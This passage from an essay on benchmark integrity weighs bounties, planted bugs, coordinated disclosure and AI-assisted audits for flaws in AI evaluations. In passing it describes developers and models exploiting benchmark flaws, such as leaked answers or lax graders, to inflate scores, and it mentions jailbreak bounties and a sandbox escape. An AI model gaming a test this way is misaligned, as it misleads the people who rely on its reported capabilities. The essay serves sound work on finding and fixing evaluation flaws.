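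Ozment also gives two reasons a company might not want a bounty. It would have to pay for reports that it used to get for free, and the public might take a long list of repaired flaws as a sign of poor work. Both problems apply to AI evaluations. CORE-Bench's maintainers got their error reports from Nicholas Carlini without offering a reward, and a benchmark with 40 published corrections may look worse than one that nobody has examined.

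### Who should buy the flaws

A bounty paid by the maintainer is only one kind of market. *Vulnerability markets*, a talk Böhme gave at a hacker congress in 2005, discussed bug auctions, circles that share vulnerabilities among their members, insurance against attacks, and derivatives. A derivative here is a contract that pays out if a certain flaw comes to light. One might pay $100 if a benchmark's maintainers confirm faults in more than 5% of its tasks this year. If it trades at $30, traders think there is roughly a 30% chance of that happening. Someone who finds a flaw could buy contracts, publish the flaw and make a profit without any payment from the maintainers. But anyone who had sold such contracts would profit from keeping the flaw secret.

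Whether a market for flaws helps users can depend on who buys them. Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, model a company that buys vulnerabilities from finders and sells warnings to subscribers. They compare it with CERT, a coordination centre that took reports from volunteers, contacted the vendor and later warned everyone for free. The company's payments uncover more flaws. But once its subscribers are protected, the company gains from leaking each flaw, because attacks on everyone else make a subscription more valuable. In the model, users almost always do worse with this company than with CERT, usually even when no volunteers report flaws and CERT has nothing to pass on.

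A ban on leaks helps, but the company still charges more than some users will pay. With the ban, it does better than CERT only if volunteers seldom find flaws on their own. Kannan and Telang find that a publicly funded body that pays finders and warns everybody for free works best.

Even that body should sometimes offer nothing, because a bounty also goes to people who would have reported the flaw anyway. Let γ be the chance that a finder discovers the flaw without making any effort (an attacker has the same chance), M the scale of search costs, and θ² the largest loss that any user could suffer. In the model, paying finders stops being worthwhile when γ reaches

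2θ³ / (48M² − 4Mθ² + θ³)

In one of Kannan and Telang's graphs, M = 24 and θ = 7, which puts the cut-off at about 3%. In another, M = 6 and θ = 10, which puts it above 100%, so paying always helps. The case for a bounty is therefore strongest when flaws do a lot of damage and are fairly cheap to look for.

A firm that sold private lists of benchmark flaws would have much the same incentives as the company in the model. Its best customers might be labs that wanted to exploit the flaws, and it would lose business whenever a maintainer repaired one. A bounty for evaluation flaws should therefore come from the maintainer, or from a funder who requires a repair that everyone can use.

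### A race to find the flaw first

The most detailed argument that bounties pay for themselves comes from Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*. Their model of a severe vulnerability is a race with four steps:

1. A software vendor chooses a release date and announces its bounties.
2. After the release, n ethical researchers and m attackers each decide how hard to search. The cost of searching rises with the square of the effort.
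3. Each searcher's chance of being first starts at 1/(n + m). It goes up if the searcher works harder than the average rival and down if the searcher does less.
4. The first finder takes everything. A researcher who wins gets the bounty b and a gain in reputation r. An attacker who wins gets W, and the vendor suffers a loss L.

Let K be the probability that the software contains such a vulnerability, and suppose that researchers and attackers have the same search cost, k. The vendor's best bounty is then

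b = ½(L + W − r) − ½k(n + m)(n + m − 1)/(mK)

The bounty should rise with the damage an attacker could do and with what the attacker stands to gain. It should fall when researchers already get plenty of recognition, or when searching is so expensive that extra money buys little extra effort.

In an evaluation, the attacker is a developer that finds a flaw and keeps it secret to raise its own scores. Suppose two researchers and two such developers are looking for a flaw that certainly exists. The flaw is worth $50,000 to a developer and does $100,000 of damage, a researcher gains a net $2,000 in reputation, and k is $20,000. The best bounty is then $14,000, which raises the chance that a researcher finds the flaw first from 30% to 36%. On average, the vendor pays about $5,000 and avoids about $5,800 of damage, for a net gain of only about $800.

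If the damage were $200,000, the best bounty would be $64,000 and the researchers would win 57% of the time. If the damage were less than $72,000, the best bounty would be zero. A maintainer who counted only its own small share of the damage might therefore offer no bounty, while a funder acting for all users would offer a large one.

An AI model may also find a flaw by chance during training, without anyone at the lab having looked for one. A bounty can't discourage that, but it doesn't need to in this model of bounties, where it works only by making researchers search harder and has no effect on attackers' effort.

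Treating the search for flaws as a race that ends with the first discovery understates, in one respect, the case for bounties on benchmarks. That model suits software because an attack usually alerts the vendor. But a developer can exploit a flaw in a benchmark for a long time without disclosing it, and others can exploit the same flaw. A researcher who finds it second still helps everyone by reporting it, so a maintainer should pay for any flaw they didn't know about, even if a lab has known about it for a year.

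The race doesn't describe false failures, since nobody profits by exploiting them in the ordinary sense. They are closer to the paper's minor bugs, for which the best bounty is half the expected loss from users running into the bug. If a false failure would cost $4,000 and users have a 50% chance of hitting it, the bounty should be $1,000.

Gal-Or and colleagues also find that a vendor with a bounty releases its software earlier, because it can rely on outsiders to catch some of the flaws its own testers miss. They treat this result cautiously and insist that bounties should add to internal testing. Still, a benchmark's creators would face the same temptation to publish first and let the public check the answers. The gains from a bounty also depend on the vendor's ability to check reports and fix flaws, which too many poor reports can overwhelm.

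### Planting a flaw for searchers to find

People may not bother to search a benchmark that might have no bugs. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, propose planting a bug and paying people for finding that one too. In their model, people search if they expect to earn more than the search costs them. A real bug may be hard to find or not exist at all, whereas the planted bug certainly exists and the organiser can make it as easy to find as it likes. One planted bug is enough, because the organiser would attract more searchers by adding the money for a second, harder bug to the prize for the easy one.

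Their numerical example, restated in dollars, has two people who might search. Searching would cost each of them between zero and $10,000, with every amount equally likely. There is a 50% chance that a real flaw exists, and if it does, each searcher has a 50% chance of finding it. The organiser values finding the real flaw at $20,000 and has $5,000 for prizes.

If the organiser offers the whole $5,000 for the real flaw, people search only if searching costs them less than about $1,210. Moving roughly $1,600 of the prize to a planted flaw that every searcher will find raises that cut-off to about $2,220. The chance that someone finds an existing real flaw rises from 12% to 21%, and the organiser's expected net gain rises from $882 to $1,111. With a budget above about $9,400, the planted flaw adds nothing, because the prize for the real one attracts enough people by itself. Planting a flaw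 is therefore most useful to maintainers who are short of money, including many academic ones.

Planted flaws also help with the weakness in Schechter's measure. If several people report the planted flaw and nobody reports a real one, at least some searching has taken place. If nobody reports the planted flaw either, the unclaimed reward means very little. (An easy planted flaw can't show that anyone looked hard enough to find a difficult one.)

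The organiser must be able to prove afterwards that it planted the flaw. Gersbach and colleagues suggest, among other methods, a cryptographic commitment, in which the organiser publishes a sealed digital record of the flaw before the search and opens it at the end. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, one deliberately wrong answer would change a score by at most 0.2 percentage points, and the maintainers could correct published scores after the search. But they would have to plant the wrong answer before the first release, or searchers could find it by comparing versions.

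### Bounties on tests and research so far

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is the most direct trial of this approach. Its organisers offered question writers a share of $500,000 in prizes. After releasing the benchmark in early 2025, they ran a bug bounty for errors and removed faulty questions. That July, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. The organisers later reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

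An answer that conflicts with a published paper isn't necessarily wrong, and the two reviews used different standards. But even the lower figure means that many doubtful answers remained after the bounty, so its end was poor evidence that the answers were sound. The questions were written to be hard even for specialists, so checking one could take hours, and few people could check many of them.

The Generative Red Team 2 event, at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, paid for flaws in a model's documentation. Its 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and had to demonstrate that the documentation needed more information about the model's purposes, abilities or hazards. A panel representing the developer decided which reports earned cash. The event was closer to an evaluation bounty than to a jailbreak contest, because a report could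 succeed by showing that a published claim about the model was wrong or incomplete.

ERROR, a programme based at the University of Bern, pays people to look for mistakes in published scientific papers. It started with 250,000 Swiss francs to examine 100 papers over four years. A reviewer can earn up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious the errors are. The paper's authors must agree to the review. They receive 250 francs for taking part and another 250 if the reviewer finds no more than minor errors.

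The fixed fee moves some of the risk from the searcher to the buyer. In the earlier example, a $1,000 fee for searching would cut the bounty the searcher needs from $8,000 to $3,000. The buyer's expected cost per search would stay at $1,600, but the searcher would earn $1,000 instead of nothing in the four out of five searches that find no flaw. Someone could take the fee and barely look, but the buyer could check for this at little cost by planting a flaw and seeing whether the searcher reports it.

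The big labs' bounties are aimed elsewhere. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from when GPT-5.5 was current, describes their terms:

| Lab | What the bounties mainly cover | Top reward listed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents that cause material harm; jailbreaks on biological risks | $25,000 |
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks that draw out harmful biological information | $35,000 |
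| Google | Harmful actions, data leaks and other security faults in its AI products | $20,000 |

None of the listed categories covers flaws in evaluations. A report about a faulty safety test might conceivably qualify anyway, because OpenAI accepts other reports of problems that could harm users, and Google may reward other security or abuse issues at its discretion. But that chance is too uncertain to justify spending $2,000 on a search.

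The jailbreak bounties themselves rely on evaluations. OpenAI's biological programme, for instance, pays $25,000 for a jailbreak that gets past all five of its test questions. If the grading is too lax, OpenAI will pay for a false pass, so it has a good reason to get at least that test right.

OpenAI's programme for harmful agents also shows that payment figures alone can't explain why a bounty rewards few reports. According to the post, the programme had rewarded only six reports since July 2025, and its recent average payment was $250, the minimum. The post says the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but it also considers that few people may know about the programme or that OpenAI may interpret its rules narrowly.

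### A price list for a 500-task benchmark

A maintainer running a bounty would need to publish prices. The simplest method is to pay for each task that a flaw affects. In an invented example, the maintainer of an ordinary capability benchmark might pay $200 for each task with a false pass and $100 for each task with a false failure.

| Tasks affected | Share of the benchmark | Example | Reward for a false pass | Reward for a false failure |
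|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | One wrong reference answer | $200 | $100 |
| 10 | 2% | The same mistake in a group of related tests | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 50 | 10% | A fault in one part of the test environment | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 500 | 100% | A fault in the grader that affects every task | $100,000 | $50,000 |

The maintainer pays less for reports of false failures because labs already have a reason to report them. That incentive is reversed on tests for dangerous capabilities, so there the maintainer should swap the rates for false failures and false passes.

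Finders gain nothing by splitting one large flaw into 50 small reports, because the price per task is constant. If the maintainer pays for each task only once, the total bill can't exceed $100,000.

Payment could instead depend on how much a flaw changes the scores. If the leak that inflated IQuest-Coder-V1's result had exposed answers in all 500 tasks, it would have earned $100,000 under this table, but correcting for it lowered the score by only 26 tasks, which would be worth $5,200. The smaller sum looks more reasonable in hindsight, but only recent models seemed to exploit that leak, so a price based on scores would have offered almost nothing to someone who found it early, when a repair would have prevented the most trouble.

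This table would mostly attract reports of broad flaws. An outsider who needs more than $8,000 would search only for false passes that affect more than 40 tasks, or false failures that affect more than 80. Someone who notices a single wrong answer by chance might report it for $100, or for nothing.

The rates are too low to pay for a systematic check. The 82 faulty tasks that OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found, mostly false failures, would earn about $8,200. The audit reviewed each of 138 tasks at least six times. If each review took an hour and cost $100, the total was at least $82,800, and even one review per task would have cost $13,800. A maintainer could raise the rates tenfold, but the maximum bill would then be $1 million. The evidence on whether higher prices would bring in more serious flaws comes from software.

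### Could payment tempt people to plant or leak flaws?

A question writer could plant a wrong answer and have a friend report it for the reward. Ozment raises the same worry about a company's programmers working with outside testers, and suggests contractual penalties and sting operations. Benchmarks that pay their contributors can more simply withhold payment for any question found to have an error. If a writer forfeits $500 for a flawed question and the friend who reports it earns $200, the pair ends up $300 worse off than if the question had been sound. The maintainer doesn't need to prove that the error was deliberate.

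This works only while the forfeited fee is larger than the bounty. A programmer who built the grader could plant a fault worth a $100,000 bounty, far more than any fee the maintainer could hold back. For large rewards, the maintainer would have to check who introduced the fault, which the code's history normally shows, and require the finder's name. That would put off some honest finders, such as lab employees. An independent judge who knew the finder's name but kept it from the maintainer would be a reasonable compromise.

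Someone could also post a benchmark's answers online and then claim a reward for finding the leak. The maintainer can avoid this by paying only for leaks through the benchmark's own files and test environment, which an outsider can't tamper with. It would still want reports of copies elsewhere on the web, but shouldn't pay for them.

It is harder to stop a finder from reporting a flaw to the maintainer and also selling it to a developer before it is fixed. Brokers who buy software vulnerabilities face the same problem. They typically pay half the price at once, a quarter after 30 days if the flaw is still secret, and the last quarter after another 30 days, according to The Register's *So you’ve got a zero-day* (2018). Ozment similarly proposes cutting a reward if attackers use the flaw before the vendor fixes it.

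On a $20,000 reward, the brokers' schedule would hold back $10,000. That would deter a finder from selling the flaw to a developer for $5,000, but not for $50,000. An honest finder would also lose the withheld money if someone else discovered and published the same flaw. The maintainer would have a reason to let the flaw slip out and save that money, so the third party who judges the reports should also hold the prize fund. Fixing flaws quickly would deter secret sales more than any payment schedule, because a secret flaw is worth little to a developer if the maintainer is about to fix it.

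## The case for coordinated disclosure and legal protection

Several people who found the flaws described above, including Nicholas Carlini and the programmers who traced IQuest-Coder-V1's leak, reported them for free. The person who audited all of SWE-Bench Pro tried to do the same but got no reply. A bounty would not have changed much for these people, because they had already found the flaws and wanted to report them.

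Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw first to the people who can fix it, then publishing it after an agreed time. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, ban or prosecute people who test and report in good faith. The case for both is that people who find flaws lack a safe and obvious place to report them more than they lack money.

The outsider in the earlier example gains $3,000 in reputation from reporting a flaw and spends $1,000 worth of effort on it. If reporting also carries a 1% chance of a $200,000 legal bill, the expected cost rises to $3,000 and the outsider gains nothing. A maintainer who never replies has a similar effect, because a finder gets little credit for a flaw that nobody confirms. A working reporting channel and a legal safe harbour would restore the $2,000 net gain without a bounty.

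Coordinated disclosure and legal protection would not persuade the outsider to start looking. Even if reporting cost nothing, a one-in-five chance of $3,000 is worth $600, and the search costs $2,000. Better disclosure therefore mainly helps with flaws that somebody has already found. Removing the $1,000 cost of reporting would also lower the bounty needed to start a search from $8,000 to $7,000.

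### How it works in software

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a finder who keeps asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until nobody is left to tell. The finder usually starts by reporting the flaw privately to the vendor (the company or project that makes the software). If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects several vendors, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help.

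The coordinator's staff check the report, decide whether to take the case, contact the vendor and plan a public notice. They can decline a valid report if the flaw is minor or they are short of time, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendor has a fix. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing an industry standard. The finder gets public credit and can ask CERT/CC to withhold their name from the vendor. If the vendor disputes the finding, CERT/CC publishes the vendor's statement too.

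Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. For more than a decade before that, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019, since updated). Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period, which Project Zero allows when a fix is nearly ready. It published the remaining 60 without a fix. Some vendors would surely have been as quick without a deadline, but the numbers show that 90 days is a realistic target for most software.

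Google's Project Zero has changed its disclosure policy several times. From January 2020 it waited the full 90 days by default, even when the vendor fixed the flaw sooner, in the hope of more thorough patches and wider adoption, Security Magazine reported. In 2021 it adopted its current *90+30 policy*. If a vendor fixes a flaw within 90 days, Project Zero waits another 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. If the fix arrives on day 47, for example, Project Zero publishes on day 77. If there is no fix by day 90 and no grace period, it publishes on day 90. For flaws that attackers are already using, the vendor has seven days to release a fix.

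In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces that it has reported a flaw within about a week of reporting it. The announcement gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025), announcing the trial, explains that component makers often have a fix ready long before phone makers build it into their products. Phone makers who see the early notice know to expect a fix.

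The trial was still running in November 2026. On 3 November, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed six flaws whose deadlines had passed without a fix, five of them in Android or Google's Pixel phones. A fixed deadline makes it harder for a company's researchers to treat their employer leniently, which would matter if labs ran disclosure programmes for benchmarks on which they also compete.

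### What exists for AI

The most prominent proposal to bring this system to AI is *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors from computer science, law, security and policy. It concerns flaws in general-purpose AI systems. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its three recommendations:

1. Finders should use a standard flaw report. It identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy that the flaw violates. If the flaw is a kind of output, the report should also give its frequency, since a model may misbehave on one attempt and not on the next.
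2. Developers should run disclosure programmes with a broad scope, and these should include a safe harbour. Finders should be able to report anonymously and stay in touch with the developer while it reproduces and repairs the flaw.
3. A new Disclosure Coordination Center should pass reports to everyone affected, set the date of publication for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time.

The third recommendation is based on the observation that flaws often transfer, so a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. The ways people report flaws now don't guarantee a fix. Longpre says in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that finders either email the developer and never hear of the flaw again or shame the company on social media.

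*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Their forms range from seven fields, for OpenAI's on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, to 53, for MITRE's ATLAS database of attacks on AI. Long forms discourage finders, while short ones leave out details the recipient needs, such as whether the finder used a model through its website or through another company's product.

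Eight of the 12 systems share reports with other organisations in some way. But the survey found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both. A finder who wants every affected company to know has to fill in a separate form for each one. Many of the researchers consulted didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

FLARE-AI is an open-source form meant to avoid this repetition. It has six required fields, up to 30 in total, and can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases. Finders can also download the report and send it themselves, in which case FLARE-AI stores nothing. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether FLARE-AI increases reports or speeds up repairs,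 so the case for it still rests on finders' accounts of what discourages them from reporting.

Those accounts fit a wider survey of companies. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, drawn from lists by the market research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 36% of the companies. About 40% paid bounties, but only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that provide models, 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI.

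Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% contained a safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of the others. Across both groups, roughly 54 of 264 companies, or one in five, had such a clause. These figures cover public policies, and a company without a clause might still treat finders decently, but a finder can't know that in advance.

Piao and colleagues also recorded which flaws the policies accept. Companies usually welcomed reports of stolen data or unauthorised access. Only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them, and one of seven accepted hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A common reason for excluding a flaw was that the finder couldn't demonstrate an effect on security, which would also rule out a wrong answer key.

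### What the law protects

A company can ban or sue a finder who breaks its terms of service, which may prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies deter independent safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to waive some terms of service, and to support a researcher if someone else brings a claim. The promise covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls (HackerOne, 2026).

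Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, one of two American laws that cause most of the remaining worry, forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. It has an exemption for security research, but in October 2024 the authorities refused to add one for research into whether AI systems are trustworthy (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

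The reason for the refusal was fairly good news for researchers. In the Copyright Office's view, using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban and getting round rate limits do not by themselves violate Section 1201. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that bypassing encryption to study, say, a model's accuracy could still be illegal.

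The other law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under it. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, so a company could still sue.

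American law may change, but not soon. The U.S. Copyright Office reconsiders exemptions every three years. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets 7 December 2026 as the deadline for the first comments on ten groups of proposals. The exemptions the Office renews will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

European Union law concentrates on the companies that receive reports. The NIS 2 Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to have a process for coordinated disclosure. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the same of manufacturers of digital products, with full compliance due in December 2027, though some duties to report vulnerabilities began in September 2026. Protection for the finder depends largely on national law. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* notes that France, for example, protects people who report a vulnerability in good faith,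 provided they tell only the national cybersecurity agency. That condition would suit a benchmark badly, because finders would lose protection if they told the people who can correct the test.

Most of this law hardly affects someone who studies a public benchmark. Anyone can download the tasks in SWE-bench and read the tests without bypassing any access controls. The legal risk starts when a finder needs somebody else's system to confirm a flaw. An outsider who prompted a commercial model as extensively as OpenAI did in its contamination check might lose the account. If a finder submits an empty solution to a leaderboard to see whether the grader accepts it, the operator could mistake the test for cheating.

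Someone looking for flaws in an AI evaluation may need permission from the lab whose model they use, the maintainer of the test and the company that hosts it. A safe harbour from one doesn't bind the others. For public benchmarks, a place to report flaws probably matters more than legal protection, but legal risk could well be the bigger obstacle for private tests and contamination checks. Employees who find flaws in their own lab's tests face different risks, which a safe harbour for outsiders doesn't reduce.

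Safe harbours can also come with conditions that favour the lab. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure terms ask researchers not to reveal a vulnerability without notice from the company, although the terms also support the right to publish and describe this restriction as a way to coordinate timing. Some delay is reasonable for a security hole, but if the flaw is a false pass that raises the lab's own score, the lab benefits for as long as disclosure is delayed. An independent coordinator should therefore set the disclosure date, and the safe harbour should still protect a finder who publishes on that date without the lab's agreement.

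### Whom to tell about a flawed evaluation

An evaluation's maintainer should hear about a flaw first, because only they can correct the official version. Labs that have published scores need to know in order to correct them. The news should then reach everyone who relied on the scores, including ranking firms, buyers and government institutes.

The difficult decision is when to tell the labs. CERT/CC shares reports before publication with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products aren't vulnerable. Google Project Zero by default tells only the vendor, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. For a false pass, it is safer to follow Project Zero and tell only the benchmark's maintainer at first, since a lab with a score on the benchmark could tune its next model to the loophole before the maintainer closes it. A false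 failure on an ordinary capability test doesn't carry this risk, so the finder can tell everyone at once.

Flaws in tests for dangerous capabilities need a different order of disclosure. If the grader has been rejecting correct answers, a lab may be about to release a model that is more dangerous than its score suggests. The finder should immediately tell the lab's safety staff and any government institute that tested the model. Telling only the lab would be a mistake, because the lab benefits from keeping this type of flaw quiet.

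For a false pass on an ordinary benchmark, the software timetables could be combined as follows.

| When | Who hears | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Maintainer and coordinator | The full report |
| By day 7 | Everyone | The name and version of the benchmark, and the deadline |
| When the fix is ready, by day 45 | Every lab with a published score, on the same day | The corrected version and the list of affected tasks |
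| 30 days after the fix | Everyone | The full report and any corrected scores |

If the maintainer releases a fix on day 20, the labs have until day 50 to rerun their models. If there is no fix by day 45, the coordinator publishes then, or up to 14 days later if the maintainer has nearly finished. CERT/CC's 45 days seem a better starting point than Project Zero's 90, since a benchmark fix doesn't have to reach millions of phones. CORE-Bench's maintainers needed only three days to check Carlini's report, but a small academic team that has to rewrite the tests for 80 tasks would need much longer.

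The notice in the first week would help someone choosing between two models whose scores differ by a point, but it could also help a lab find and exploit the flaw. Project Zero's notices mostly avoid this risk, because knowing that Android has an unnamed flaw somewhere gives an attacker almost no help. A benchmark, however, may consist of a few hundred tasks and one grader, so a lab that knows there is a flaw could search the whole benchmark in a day or two. The coordinator might reasonably skip the notice for a small benchmark with an easily exploited flaw.

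A shorter deadline makes sense when a published score already depends on the flaw, because this is the closest equivalent to an attack in progress. IQuestLab had announced its inflated score before anyone noticed the leak. Keeping the leak private for 45 days would have left that score uncorrected without protecting anything, because the SWE-bench team had already fixed the current version.

### What counts as a fix

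A software vendor fixes a flaw by releasing a patch. For an evaluation, the right repair depends on the type of flaw, and published scores need attention too.

When a benchmark's tasks, tests or environments are faulty, its maintainers should release a new numbered version, and labs should state which version they ran. IQuestLab's use of an old copy resembles the delay that worries Project Zero, between the release of a fix and its adoption. Evaluators who keep their own modified copies, as CAISI does with CVE-Bench, have to fix those copies separately.

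If the grader misjudged models' answers, rescoring them may be enough. Anthropic, for example, regraded GPT-5's saved answers on BrowseComp-Plus with corrected instructions. Rescoring takes few resources if labs keep the answers. It doesn't work well for leaks, because removing a leaked answer doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task without it. Those tasks need a rerun with the leak blocked, like the one Anthropic did on BrowseComp.

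If models have learned a benchmark's answers in training, changing the grader won't fix the problem, and the maintainer has to replace the tasks or retire the benchmark. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) points out that maintainers have had little guidance on when and how to do this, and proposes criteria for retiring a benchmark fully or in part. The removal of one impossible task from CORE-Bench was a very small partial retirement.

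Readers also need to be able to see that a benchmark has been retired. After OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, the old scores stayed in press releases and comparison tables. A coordinator should keep a case open until each affected lab has corrected its score, withdrawn it or labelled it as coming from the faulty version. Labelling will often be the only option for older models, because the lab may have stopped running them.

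### When the maintainer has moved on

Many benchmarks come from academic teams whose members graduate or change jobs, so a finder may write to an address that nobody reads. In software, CERT/CC counts its 45 days before disclosure from its first attempt to contact the vendor, so a vendor can't delay disclosure by ignoring the message. A benchmark coordinator should do the same and use the waiting period to look for someone else who can fix the benchmark.

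Publishing a flaw would only warn users, and the broken test would stay online. Somebody could release a corrected copy, as Anthropic effectively did for τ²-bench. But if three labs each repair an abandoned benchmark differently, their scores are no longer comparable, and each lab has an incentive to repair the faults that hurt its own models. The coordinator could prevent this by choosing one corrected version, preferably from a group with no model on the leaderboard. If nobody volunteers, the website that hosts the benchmark should mark it as retired.

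Maintainers could make coordinated disclosure easier by naming a successor when they release a benchmark and giving that person permission to change it. This takes almost no effort and would save a coordinator weeks of searching for someone who can fix the benchmark.

A maintainer may also reply but refuse to change anything, perhaps because the strict test was intentional. When a vendor tells Project Zero that it won't fix a flaw, the team publishes the details without waiting for the deadline and adds its own assessment of the vendor's response. For benchmarks, it would also be useful to publish the maintainer's statement, as CERT/CC does with vendors' statements. Some maintainers who reject a correction will be right, since even experts disagreed about some of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam.

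### Whether existing channels would take the report

The labs' reporting channels mostly wouldn't accept a report about a flaw in someone else's benchmark. OpenAI invites reports of flaws that people discover "in our systems". Of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey, the four that belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept only reports about the company's own systems. A flaw in a benchmark that a university maintains is outside their scope, even if the lab quotes its score on that benchmark in every launch. OpenAI might accept a report about its own BrowseComp, but the bounty terms described earlier don't offer a reward for it.

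The other eight systems take reports about any company's AI, but they are meant for vulnerabilities, hazards or incidents of harm. CERT/CC would probably accept a report of a security hole in the software that runs an evaluation, but it would have little reason to accept one about a wrong reference answer. The AI Incident Database accepts hazards as well as incidents, so someone might argue that a broken bioweapons test belongs there. That would put the flaw on record, though nobody at the database could repair the test.

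FLARE-AI comes closest. Its definition of a flaw is broad, but it still refers to undesirable effects from using an AI system, whereas a benchmark that leaks its answers is a defect in the test. Its recipients are developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases. Its list of people consulted has no category for benchmark maintainers, although one expert came from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks.

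People who find a flaw are left with email, social media or a public issue on the benchmark's GitHub page, which everyone can read before the maintainer has acted. In August 2026, an AI company that had found a flaw in evaluation infrastructure told METR, AISI and other evaluators before publishing. Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* calls for a "broad exchange" so that the community can repair such weaknesses quickly.

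Extending FLARE-AI would be easier than building a new system, because its code is open and its designers expect others to add fields and recipients. A report on an evaluation would need the benchmark's version, the affected tasks, whether the flaw produces false passes or false failures, and any published scores that depend on it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that coordinators let organisations subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for instance, would receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model. If each benchmark had a tag, a ranking firm or a government institute could subscribe to the tests it uses, and the finder would not have to work out which organisations to notify. If a flaw produces false passes, the coordinator would have to withhold the details from subscribers until the maintainer had a fix.

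## The case for maintainers auditing their own evaluations with AI

A maintainer who finds a flaw in their own benchmark needs no reporting channel, safe harbour or bounty, because they can fix it themselves. Finding flaws used to be the obstacle, because somebody had to read every task along with its tests and reference answer, as OpenAI's engineers did for part of SWE-bench Verified. AI models can now do much of that reading for a few dollars. Supporters of self-auditing therefore argue that maintainers should check their benchmarks for flaws before release and keep checking afterwards.

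Cheap searches also help developers that want to exploit a flaw. If the maintainer doesn't look, somebody with worse motives may well look first.

### What a search costs

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that looks for contradictions between the parts of a task. It gives a language model the instructions, the reference solution, the grading script and the details of the test environment in a single request. The model infers what the task requires, compares the other parts with it, and merges any findings that one repair would fix. Each finding comes with a severity, a confidence score and a pointer to the relevant lines, so a person can check it.

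ScienceAgentBench is a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed several times. BenchGuard still found 12 defects, and the creators confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used another. Another task asked for chemical structures in a standard notation, but the grader looked for the drugs' names, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Tu and colleagues attribute such oversights to the curse of knowledge, meaning that people who have written a solution stop noticing which of their choices the instructions leave out.

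BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allowed a more independent test. Experts had already revised 17 tasks in a 50-task version, and Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 issues. Five AI models together found 20 of the 24, and the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13. All five also flagged a reference solution that silently dropped two samples, an error the experts had not corrected. The revised version comes from Phylo, a company to which several BenchGuard researchers belong, but the paper reports that the experts worked independently of the tool.

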